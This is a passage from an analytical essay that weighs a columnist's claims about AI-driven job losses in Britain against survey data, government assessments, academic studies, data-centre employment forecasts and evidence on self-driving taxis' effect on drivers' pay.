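Jamie Dimon's remarks at Davos, on 21 January, were also more qualified than Blackhurst's summary of them. According to the World Economic Forum (2026) transcript, when asked whether half of all entry-level office jobs would go within five years, Dimon replied, "I don't know about that." He said AI would eliminate jobs, change others and "probably" add some, and he guessed that his own bank would employ fewer people in five years. He mentioned civil unrest in a thought experiment about two million American lorry drivers.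 If self-driving lorries forced them all at once out of jobs paying $150,000 a year and into jobs paying $25,000, he said, there would be unrest, so the change should be gradual.

A month later he told investors that he was urging people to prepare for a problem, not predicting one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*.

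Neither man provides much evidence that losses had begun. Dimon agreed with British ministers that holding back was no answer, because competitors and other countries would use AI anyway. But he also drew the conclusion Blackhurst wanted Starmer to draw, that governments and businesses should be ready with retraining, help with relocation, early retirement and income support if AI moved too fast for society. He said the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade had included all of these on paper and "did not work". He was willing to accept limits on layoffs if society needed them, though he preferred local incentives for companies to retrain their staff.

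### Had ministers kept quiet?

Blackhurst was wrong to write that nobody was admitting in public what AI would mean "until Stockwood broke cover". Kendall had said in her speech on 28 January that some jobs would go. A fortnight earlier, when The Independent covered Khan's speech, a spokesman for the prime minister had conceded that "some jobs will be impacted, more impacted than others". He then talked about the new roles that AI would create, which the spokesman said people should "embrace", and the government's plan for AI training.

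The narrower charge, against Starmer himself, is better supported. Kendall and an unnamed spokesman had made these admissions, while Starmer's best-known comment on the subject was still his June 2025 call to "push past" the debate. He spoke more readily about the benefits. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) recalled his ambition to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy and described the phrase as out of character for such a cautious politician.

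A prime minister has a respectable reason to hold back. City AM's *Sadiq Khan’s AI fearmongering will set London back* argued, in reply to the mayor, that New York, Paris and Singapore were pressing ahead, and that a city's leader should champion AI businesses instead of warning that they might "hollow out the workforce". Investors do listen to politicians, but so do the clerks and drivers whose jobs are at risk, and these workers have little reason to trust a government that talks only about the gains.

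The imbalance continued after the column. In May 2026 the government invited companies to apply to run self-driving taxis, and promised thousands of jobs and billions of pounds for the economy by 2035. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) noted that the government's press release quoted companies such as Uber and Waymo but no drivers. It also cited an American study which found that drivers' earnings had fallen substantially in cities with many self-driving vehicles, compared with cities with few.

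### Investment and ownership

Blackhurst asserts that more AI investment will mean more redundancies, but he doesn't explain how. The ministers replied that British companies would adopt AI no matter where the data centres were, so turning investors away would save few jobs. To answer that, he would have to show that the deals made employers adopt AI sooner or use it differently.

Blackhurst has more of a case on ownership. His claim that Britain is "nowhere" applies to technology "that is actually ours and will remain so". Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought the chip designers Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024. Britain has been good at starting such companies but bad at keeping them British-owned. Even so, foreign owners don't take all the gains. Their British employees earn wages and pay tax on them, and British patients benefit when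 a hospital uses an American model to read scans faster.

Blackhurst asks in passing where the money for a UBI would come from, and ownership matters most to that question. If the largest profits from AI go to companies in California, a British chancellor will find them harder to tax. Stockwood's windfall levy would face the same problem. Blackhurst never connects ownership to funding, although together they would have made a stronger objection to Starmer's approach than either of his company examples.

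### The missing policy

Blackhurst took the talk of UBI as a sign that "some in high places" did not expect AI to create enough jobs. Stockwood's remark is weak evidence of that. Ministers may discuss a basic income as a precaution because they are unsure what will happen. The government had also done more than Blackhurst acknowledged, as Kendall had just announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit.

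But Blackhurst was right that ministers had announced no policy to replace the income of people who lost their jobs to AI. Of the four kinds of help on Dimon's list, the government had promised large-scale retraining but had set out no new scheme for the other three. A displaced worker could claim the same benefits as anyone else out of work. The £30m that Khan backed in July was for careers advice, skills and help for small businesses, and also included no payments to replace lost wages.

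This part of the argument holds even if much of the rest is wrong. The case for preparing requires only a reasonable chance of serious job losses, not proof that AI is already destroying jobs or that investment makes the losses worse. Ministers had accepted that kind of reasoning when they took up Clifford's "asymmetric bet" on AI. Designing a payment for displaced workers in advance would cost very little if they never needed it. A government that waited for mass redundancies would have to design one while people were already missing rent payments.

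## Is AI already costing jobs in Britain?

Blackhurst wrote that the evidence "is all pointing one way", towards job losses, and complained that Starmer was ignoring it.

By December 2026 economists had produced a good deal of British evidence, and their findings differed depending on what they counted. Those who counted job adverts mostly found that employers had cut back hiring fastest in occupations where AI could do much of the work. Those who counted people in work usually found smaller effects, and one study found that employment in those occupations had grown.

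### The survey behind the 8% figure

British companies told Morgan Stanley that AI had led to net job losses of 8% over the previous twelve months, twice the international average, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal (2026).

Morgan Stanley surveyed companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries where it expected AI to have a large effect soon: retailers of food and other staples, property, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. It was not trying to describe the whole economy. *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), the bank's public summary, reports a sample of 935 executives in the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. It does not mention Britain in that list or give the number of British executives behind the 8% figure.

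Across all the countries, the executives reported cutting an average of 11% of jobs because of AI, leaving 12% unfilled, and hiring people equal to 18%. That is a net loss of 5%, though the bank reports 4%, presumably because it rounded the three figures. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* gives the breakdown by country.

| Country | Jobs cut or left unfilled | New hires | Net change |
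|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |

British companies lost about the same share of jobs as Japanese, German and Australian ones, but they hired fewer people. They also reported an average productivity gain of 11.5%, almost the same as American companies, which had added staff. If each worker produces 11.5% more, a company needs about 10% fewer workers when its sales stay flat, but the same number when its sales rise by 11.5%. The difference in employment between Britain and America may therefore have more to do with customers and costs than with AI.

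The gross figures are also hard to believe. If they were right, a British company with 1,000 staff would have cut or left empty 230 posts in one year because of AI, and hired 150 people. Few executives could distinguish changes on that scale from ordinary staff turnover, and some may have preferred to attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway. ITPro cites a study in which the forecasting firm Oxford Economics called the evidence of AI disrupting work "patchy" and doubted that companies were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

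The average also depends heavily on which companies took part. Those with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net loss of 15%, while those with fewer than 49 reported a net gain of 4%. Stephen Byrd, who leads the bank's research in this area, thought the results likely showed "the worst-case scenario" but considered them an early warning.

Morgan Stanley later repeated the survey in banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reported that British companies in these industries estimated a net job loss of 6%, against an average of 5%, while German companies reported a gain of 1%. Britain did worse than average in both surveys, so its result in the first is less likely to be due to chance. But the second survey also relied on executives' estimates.

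Official figures confirm that the 8% can't apply to the whole country, because that would mean well over two million lost jobs. Pound Sterling Live cites data from April 2026 showing that payrolls had shrunk by 74,000 over the year. For both numbers to be right, employers would have had to create more than two million jobs for reasons unrelated to AI during a hiring slump.

Broader surveys of employers produced far smaller numbers. *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, an article by the economic growth think tank British Progress, cites a representative survey of firms in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia. British firms estimated that AI had reduced their employment by 0.14% over the previous three years. Across 30 million jobs, that would be a loss of about 42,000.

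Managers have also tended to expect more cuts than they made. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents to its 2025 global survey expected AI to reduce their headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

### What government officials concluded

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) says at the start that the evidence does not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. Officials published it on 28 January 2026, the same day Kendall predicted that AI would create more jobs than it removed.

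Officials began by estimating how many workers are exposed to AI, meaning that their occupations include tasks AI could perform or improve. Using estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), they put the share at about 70% in Britain, compared with about 60% in the United States and other advanced economies. The IMF then divides exposed jobs by "complementarity", its judgement of how far a job's setting favours keeping a person in charge. A surgeon's job scores highly, unlike a data-entry clerk's, because surgical mistakes are serious and patients want a human to answer for them.

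About 35% of British workers have high exposure to AI and high complementarity with it, so it is more likely to help them than to replace them. Another 32% have high exposure and low complementarity, which puts them at greater risk. That second share is close to the 30% in the United States and equals the average for advanced economies. Britain's total exposure is unusually high mainly because so many of its workers are in the first group. Officials warned, however, that researchers had done little to check such scores against what later happened to the jobs.

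The hiring figures were more worrying. The assessment cites McKinsey's finding that British job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and by 21% in less exposed ones. It also reports that the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. But hospitality, where AI can do relatively little of the work, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

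Officials gave two reasons for not blaming AI on the basis of this evidence. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, including how much they suffer when interest rates rise. An exposure score also measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer has adopted it. Only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and in the firms that had adopted it, less than a third of employees used it. AI could hardly have replaced a large part of the workforce at that level of use, although a company may stop recruiting because it expects to need fewer people later.

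One of the studies in the assessment avoids the second problem by looking at workplaces that had actually adopted AI. Researchers in Denmark matched workers' use of AI to detailed records of their jobs and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used it intensively every day. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from others. The study is from 2025, so it provides little evidence about later AI systems.

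Officials listed the rate at which AI creates jobs as one of the gaps in the evidence. Without that number nobody can calculate a net effect, so the government's own evidence neither supported nor disproved Kendall's forecast. The new AI and the Future of Work Unit was meant to help fill the gaps.

### Counting adverts and counting workers

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, published the best-known British study in October 2025. PoliticsHome reports that it used millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Firms with workforces highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5% on average after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Almost all of the effect was in junior positions, which fell by 5.8%. eWeek's *Study Warns AI May Wipe Out 3M Low-Skilled UK Jobs by 2035* reports that jobs at higher-paying firms fell by about 9.4% over the period.

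Klein Teeselink explained to Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the research compares both firms and occupations. Suppose, for example, that a law firm and a plumbing company grow at the same pace until ChatGPT appears, and the law firm then falls behind. A general recession can't explain the gap, because it would have hurt both. AI might explain it, but so might anything else that affected only law firms around that time, such as a drop in company mergers when borrowing became expensive.

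The December 2025 version of the research, which the government assessment cites, found 3.9% fewer job adverts in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, a substantial but not extreme difference in exposure. The gap became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and then grew, but adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months. That recovery fits a pause in recruitment better than permanent job losses. The fall was concentrated in well-paid occupations, with no significant change in low-paid ones.

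Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey then examined job adverts in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, such as basic administration and data entry. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI could fare very differently, depending on which of their tasks it could take over.

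Economists at the Bank of England have found a similar pattern in British job adverts. In January, *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, reported fewer new vacancies in jobs more exposed to AI but small effects on overall employment. Schlicht (2026) revisited the question in August in *Canaries in the column?*, using data up to early 2026.

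Schlicht combined several scores of exposure to AI, adjusted them to fit the British workforce and applied them to 26 broad occupational groups. The most exposed third had lost 15% of their online job adverts, the middle third 10% and the least exposed third 6%. Adverts were down 23% in customer service and 22% in administration. The relationship disappeared when Schlicht compared whole industries instead of occupations, because an industry such as professional services includes both accountants and the people who maintain their offices. Schlicht concluded that confidently attributing the decline to AI "remains premature".

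In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Pedro Serôdio of British Progress counted people in work and found almost the opposite. Using official survey data up to March 2026, he found that employment in the British occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 5% to 10% since ChatGPT's release, depending on the measure of exposure. Employment in the least exposed occupations had fallen by 2% to 4%.

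Even programmers were doing better than the headlines implied. Their numbers were below their 2023 peak but above their 2004 to 2019 trend, and 18,000 more of them worked full-time than a year earlier. The biggest job losses were in building, factory work, warehousing and delivery. Serôdio blamed these mainly on the cost and difficulty of building in Britain, and noted that detailed planning approvals in England had fallen by about 37% since 2019.

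Serôdio did not conclude that AI was creating the extra office jobs. The exposed occupations had been growing faster for two decades, so their growth may have continued despite some job losses from AI. This seriously limits what a count of workers can show. If an occupation would have grown by 12% without AI but grew by 8% with it, the count shows growth even though the occupation has fewer jobs than it would have had without AI.

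Job adverts can also fall while employment rises, so both figures can be right. A company with 100 analysts might lose 15 each year and advertise 15 posts to keep its headcount level. If the job market worsens and only eight leave, it can advertise ten posts, a third fewer, and still finish the year with 102 analysts. Those who already have jobs there are fairly safe, but people trying to get in have five fewer openings. Britain had this kind of job market, with employers making few people redundant and few taking on new staff.

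The finding from King's is harder to reconcile with Serôdio's, because Klein Teeselink also measured employment. The results may differ because one study looked at firms and the other at occupations. A junior analyst who can't get work at a highly exposed bank may find it at a less exposed manufacturer, so employment falls at the bank but not in the occupation. The data also differ. People choose whether to have a LinkedIn profile and when to update it, while official surveys sample the whole population but include too few people to track junior staff in particular occupations closely.

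### The labour market in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 unemployment was falling. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports that the rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than in the previous quarter and that about 155,000 more people were in work. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warned against reading much into short-term movements in its survey. Some of the improvement came from a change in the sample, because people leaving it were less likely to have jobs than those entering it.

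Other figures were weaker. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October, showed 111,000 fewer employees on payrolls than a year earlier, a fall of 0.4%. Employers had 690,000 vacancies between August and October, which ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) describes as the lowest level since 2014 outside the pandemic.

Young people had suffered most. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 16.1% in the last three months of 2025, a ten-year high, according to Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its 'highest ever' levels*. Lancaster University's *Struggling labour market offers fewer opportunities for young people* later put the rate for 18- to 24-year-olds at 14.5%, when overall unemployment was 4.9%. That age group accounted for more than two-thirds of the rise in unemployment over the year. The two youth rates cover different ages, so the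 lower figure doesn't show that youth unemployment fell.

EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026) reports that 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were not in work, education or training in July to September 2026. That was 12.7% of the age group, about the same share as a year earlier. In May, the IFS's *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) warned that the fall in youth employment was approaching the size of those during the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis.

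*Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026), an analysis for the Learning and Work Institute, found that hospitality and retail, where many young people first find work, had lost 140,000 jobs over the past year. If AI were the main cause of job losses, they should be concentrated in offices, because AI can't yet do manual tasks such as carrying plates or stacking shelves.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

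Employers had several reasons unrelated to AI to recruit less. In April 2025 the government raised employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15%, and reduced the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. Before any reliefs, this added about £690 a year to the cost of employing an adult on £15,000 (4.6% of their pay) and about £1,100 for someone on £50,000 (2.2%). The minimum wage also rose, including the lower rates for younger workers.

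Economists disagree about how much damage these changes did. The Week's *Why is youth unemployment so high?* quotes Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, who told MPs that the changes had a "particular effect" on people aged 16 to 21. Alan Manning of the London School of Economics studied minimum wages set by age and found the evidence "too weak" to blame them for youth unemployment. Smaller employers told the ONS that higher labour costs might be stopping them from recruiting.

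Higher labour costs should mostly reduce low-paid jobs, while AI should mostly reduce office jobs, so the kinds of jobs being lost help to identify the cause. Higher taxes and wages explain the losses in cafés and shops well, but they don't easily explain Klein Teeselink's finding that job adverts fell for well-paid occupations and barely changed for low-paid ones.

The effect of interest rates is harder to separate from that of AI. Central banks began raising rates sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing particularly hurts technology, finance and professional services, which also employ many workers exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study by Iscenko and Millet which found that adverts for both junior and senior staff in exposed occupations had been declining since spring 2022. ChatGPT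 came out that November, so it can't have started the decline. Junior and senior adverts also fell roughly in parallel, but if AI were replacing junior work in particular, junior adverts should have fallen more.

Remote working suits many of the same jobs as AI. Schlicht describes research by Lambert and Schindler, who argue that remote working hurt entry-level jobs by changing how firms organise their staff. Training a new recruit is harder when everyone is at home, so a company may prefer someone with experience. Many firms had also hired too many people after the pandemic and needed fewer recruits while they corrected this.

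Researchers have several ways to separate these causes:

- They can compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same company in the same month. A tax rise or a fall in sales affects the whole company, so it can't easily explain why only the exposed jobs shrink.
- They can compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, or equally suited to remote work, but differ in AI exposure.
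- They can check whether the gap keeps growing after interest rates have peaked.
- They can distinguish jobs in which people use AI to do the task for them from jobs in which they use it as an assistant. AI should reduce employment mainly in the first group, while a rise in interest rates gives no reason to expect such a split.

It is hard to measure AI's effect on jobs by comparing companies that use it with companies that don't. Serôdio cites an American study of 21,600 firms in which the heaviest users of AI increased their headcount by about 10% relative to firms that had not adopted it. But fast-growing companies have more money to spend on new software, so growth may have led these firms to adopt AI rather than the other way round.

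British researchers have applied only some of these checks. The Institute for the Future of Work, for example, cites an estimate that vacancies in mid-2025 were about 5.5% lower than the earlier relationship between AI exposure and hiring would predict. The institute advises caution because the study behind it does not account for national changes such as the rise in national insurance.

The size of the slump also limits how much of it AI could explain. By January 2026 British vacancies had fallen by about half a million since 2022, according to Insurance Journal, and a fifth of the decline came from some of the industries most likely to feel AI's effects, such as IT, administration and professional services. Even if AI caused that entire fifth, about 400,000 lost vacancies would remain unexplained. This calculation is rough because some of those were office jobs in other industries that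 AI could also affect, but AI would have to have removed a great many vacancies in shops, hotels and building sites to account for most of them.

### The United States and France

American economists have better data than researchers in Britain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. The records include job titles, so they could track young workers in occupations exposed to AI directly. British tax records show who is on a payroll but not what job they do, so researchers in Britain have relied mostly on job adverts, online profiles and surveys.

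They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier.

The 19% is the gap that opened between young people's employment in the occupations more exposed to AI and in those less exposed, not a fall in employment of that size. In the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, the number of young workers fell by about 11%, while in the rest it rose by about 10%. If both groups had started with 100 workers, they would now have 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. More than a third of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. Companies reduced the number of young workers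 mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran most of the checks missing from the British work. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. It kept widening long after rates peaked. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do the work for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it as an assistant.

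The paper also acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. The gap is smaller among jobs that require similar levels of education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The paper presents its findings as an early indicator, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

American employers did not pay the British national insurance rise, yet young people in the US also had trouble getting hired in occupations exposed to AI. That makes it less likely that British taxes explain the whole problem, but it doesn't rule out interest rates or remote work, which affected both countries.

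In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to the Banque de France study *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). A separate survey for the bank by Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) concluded that researchers could not yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

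### Why past figures may understate what comes next

Employment statistics reflect decisions that employers made some time ago, often based on AI systems that are now out of date. A company may spend a year testing a system before it changes how many people it recruits. Klein Teeselink's data end in 2025 and Serôdio's in March 2026.

AI improved greatly over that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer and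 harder set.

The British government's January assessment had used an earlier METR estimate, that the length of the tasks doubled every seven months. At that rate, tasks become about three times longer in a year, compared with about ten times longer if the length doubles every 3.6 months. An official who planned on the older figure would have expected AI at the end of 2026 to be much less capable than it was.

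None of this translates directly into job losses. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and an employer can't leave important work to a system that fails half the time unless somebody checks the results. Most jobs also involve dealing with colleagues and customers, and following unwritten instructions. But a worker whose employer had little use for AI in 2024 might have good reason to worry in 2027, and a study of 2024 would not reveal that risk.

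### What the evidence supported by December 2026

Blackhurst was wrong that all the evidence pointed towards job losses. It still didn't ten months later, when unemployment had fallen and official surveys showed more people in occupations exposed to AI than before ChatGPT's release.

His claim about "non-hirings" was better supported. AI had probably made it harder for young people to start a career in office jobs exposed to it, in Britain as well as in America. Several teams using different data found weaker hiring in these jobs, and the American results are difficult to explain by interest rates or remote work alone. How much of the British decline is due to AI remains unknown. The decline began before ChatGPT, and the job adverts Klein Teeselink studied showed a recovery. Both findings suggest that a substantial part of the decline has other causes.

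The evidence is not good enough to show whether AI has caused a small net loss of jobs across the country. The 42,000 jobs implied by the representative survey of firms would be too few to stand out in national employment figures, which move by more than that for other reasons. A small net gain would be just as hard to see, but a loss anywhere near 8% would be visible.

Schlicht suggests watching whether employment falls as vacancies have, whether entry-level hiring keeps weakening, and whether firms in exposed industries adopt AI. Weak entry-level hiring is easy to overlook in a debate about redundancies, because a graduate who can't find a first job hasn't lost one. She doesn't count as a displaced worker, and an arrangement for what Stockwood called "jobs that go immediately" would not help her.

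## Does welcoming AI investment add to the job losses?

Whether AI investment adds to job losses, as Blackhurst argued, depends on what the money pays for. It can mean building data centres, opening offices for AI companies, or getting British employers to use AI in their own work. A data centre in Northumberland puts very few clerks out of work. But a government that urges employers to adopt AI, buys it for public services and licenses self-driving taxis probably makes some job losses happen sooner.

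### Jobs at the Blyth data centres

The north-eastern AI Growth Zone includes a £10bn campus at Blyth, Northumberland, backed by the American investor Blackstone. Infrastructure Intelligence's *North-east AI Growth Zone to bring £30bn investment and 5,000 jobs* reported that the campus would create more than 4,000 jobs, 1,200 of them during construction. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), forecasts that the site, which could hold ten data centres, will have only 400 permanent full-time jobs, or one for every £25m invested.

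Both figures could be right. The 400 permanent jobs and 1,200 construction jobs leave at least 2,400 of the promised total unaccounted for. Those are presumably at suppliers and other businesses, and nobody can check them against a payroll. The construction jobs are easier to verify and would be welcome because building has been losing workers, but they are temporary.

The Growth Zone may not have created any of these jobs. EuropeanPowell (2026) recounts in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the region had planning permission six months before ministers announced the zone, and that no more were planned. The further £20bn of investment that ministers mentioned was DSIT's estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity supply. These findings come from *Zoned Out*, a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which the blogger EuropeanPowell advised.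 The zone's electricity discounts could still help developers finish sooner.

The national forecasts are also disputed. TechUK, the technology industry's trade body, projects more than 40,000 additional data-centre jobs by 2035. The think tank Verdant estimated 10,400 from a database of planned sites, according to IET's *UK data centre boom could create just a quarter of promised jobs*. TechUK multiplies electrical capacity by a standard number of jobs per megawatt. Verdant says that number comes from old aggregate figures, not from staffing at new sites. Eastern Eye reports that, on Verdant's modelling, some sites could have as few as 1.6 permanent jobs per megawatt. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would have 800 permanent jobs.

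TechUK defended its projection, and a government spokesperson called the jobs-per-megawatt comparison misleading because it left out the wider economic value of computing. But when a member of the Lords asked for a figure in July 2025, DSIT replied that it had not made a specific estimate, then gave techUK's number, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025).

US evidence supports the lower estimates. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* cites research on about $10bn of data-centre deals that received at least $811m in tax breaks and were expected to create 837 permanent jobs, at close to $1m of public money per job.

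*Data centres*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, defends these projects better by arguing that the real case for building a data centre is productivity. It counts the workers a data centre needs as a cost to the economy, because they could be doing something else. This is sound economics, but it gives ministers little reason to include job totals in their press releases.

### What a moratorium would achieve

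Ian Lavery, the Labour MP for Blyth and Ashington, asked Burnham in September 2026 to support a pause on new data centres. Lavery said many of his constituents were worried about job losses, misinformation and the infrastructure AI needed. *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham declined, saying data centres could be "the magnet that clusters in other investment over time".

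Lavery's constituents had good reason to doubt the promised jobs, but a pause would do little to protect their existing ones. A finance administrator in Ashington is at risk if her employer buys software that processes invoices, wherever that software runs. Much of it will probably run abroad. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

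A hospital or bank that insists on keeping its records in Britain may be an exception, because a shortage of British computing power could delay its use of AI. Data centres could also lead to job losses unrelated to what AI can do, because they compete with other businesses for electricity. They use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and their consumption could rise fourfold by 2030. If a factory has to wait longer for a grid connection because a data centre is ahead of it in the queue, its owner may expand somewhere else.

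Offices do more for employment than data centres. An AI company that opens one in London hires researchers, engineers and lawyers on high salaries, and they pay British taxes. It also hires salespeople to persuade British employers to use more AI. An office might therefore speed up job losses more than a data centre would, although the company could sell to British customers from Dublin instead.

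### When the government speeds up adoption

Blackhurst's argument is strongest on adoption. Kendall wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and the government was paying for training and programmes to support this. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* estimated that full adoption by British firms could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equivalent to the annual output of 6 million workers. Firms could use the time saved to produce more, but some would cut staff instead.

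Competition would push many private companies to adopt AI without any encouragement, so government policy mainly affects how soon they do it. The timing affects how many of their staff lose their jobs. Suppose an employer has 1,000 clerks, will eventually need only 600, and loses 8% of them each year to retirement and other jobs. If the change takes six or seven years, the employer can reach 600 by not replacing people who leave. If it takes three years, about 780 clerks will still be there, and 180 of them will lose their jobs. Either way, there will be 400 fewer posts for young applicants.

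Ministers have much more control in public services, which face no foreign competitors. In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, Powell (2026) notes that the government has suggested 62% of the most junior civil servants' work could be automated. Powell, who works at the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), expects private employers to follow the government's example and cut headcount.

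The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce*, also from 2024, estimated that using AI as fully as possible would save £41bn a year on the public-sector wage bill. That figure excludes frontline workers such as nurses, whose time savings the institute did not expect to lead to job cuts. The institute's cost estimate includes redundancy payments. Ministers could spend the savings on more nurses and teachers, so total public employment need not fall, but a benefits clerk who loses her job can't retrain as a nurse in a few months.

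### Self-driving taxis

The government has even more control over self-driving taxis, because a company can't provide the rides from abroad and needs permission to carry passengers. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Day, says an operator with no safety driver needs vehicle approval and registration, a special order for the vehicle, and a listing under a 2018 law. To run a passenger service, it also needs a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

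The government opened applications on 22 May 2026 with a press release, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), in which it promised jobs and growth in general terms. According to Jones Day, the government's full forecast was up to 38,000 new jobs and an industry worth £42bn by 2035. Taxis and buses may account for only a small part of that. In the press release, Mike Hawes of the SMMT, the motor industry's trade body, expected automated passenger services to be worth about £3.7bn a year by 2040.

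The press release does not mention what will happen to people who already drive for a living. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, spoke of "high-skilled jobs across the UK", which few taxi drivers could move into quickly. England alone has well over 300,000 licensed taxi and private-hire drivers. If self-driving vehicles replaced one in eight of them, the losses would cancel out the 38,000 jobs forecast.

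Drivers' hourly pay fell by between 3.8% and 6.9% over a year in four American cities where self-driving taxis were operating (San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix), according to Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reports that pay rose by 1% in places without them. Later Gridwise figures, reported by Quartz, show that drivers in five areas with self-driving taxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

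Some drivers describe much larger losses. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* quotes experienced drivers in Austin whose earnings fell by 30% to 40% after Waymo, the American self-driving taxi company, arrived. The drivers who lost most were probably the most willing to talk about it. But even the smaller average losses are worrying, because self-driving taxis were not yet competing on price, and drivers could lose far more work if Waymo becomes the cheapest option. In the San Francisco Bay Area, The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* put the average Waymo trip at $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft.

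Comparing cities doesn't prove that self-driving taxis caused the whole decline, because Waymo chooses where to operate and those cities may differ from the rest in other ways. Gig workers' earnings also fell by 2% across the United States in 2025. In Britain, drivers' pay has fallen without any competition from self-driving cars. The TUC's *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* cites Oxford University research finding that Uber drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023. The TUC thinks companies' pricing decisions largely determine what happens to drivers when self-driving taxis arrive, so the conditions attached to permits could matter as much as the number of vehicles.

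Taxi driving has also been a fallback for people who lose other jobs. Taj Ali writes in Hyphen that the carmaker Vauxhall made 2,000 workers redundant in Luton in 2002, including his father, and that many of them became taxi drivers. An office worker who loses her job to AI in the 2030s may find fewer such jobs available.

Refusing permits would protect drivers' jobs while the refusal lasted. It would also deny passengers a new service, which could be particularly useful to disabled people who can't drive, and it might lead to more road deaths if self-driving cars turn out to be safer. Ministers may well be right to grant the permits, but they can't defend that decision by saying the jobs would go anyway, as they can with a data centre. According to Ali, Burnham's team was sceptical about the rollout.

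### Where the profits go

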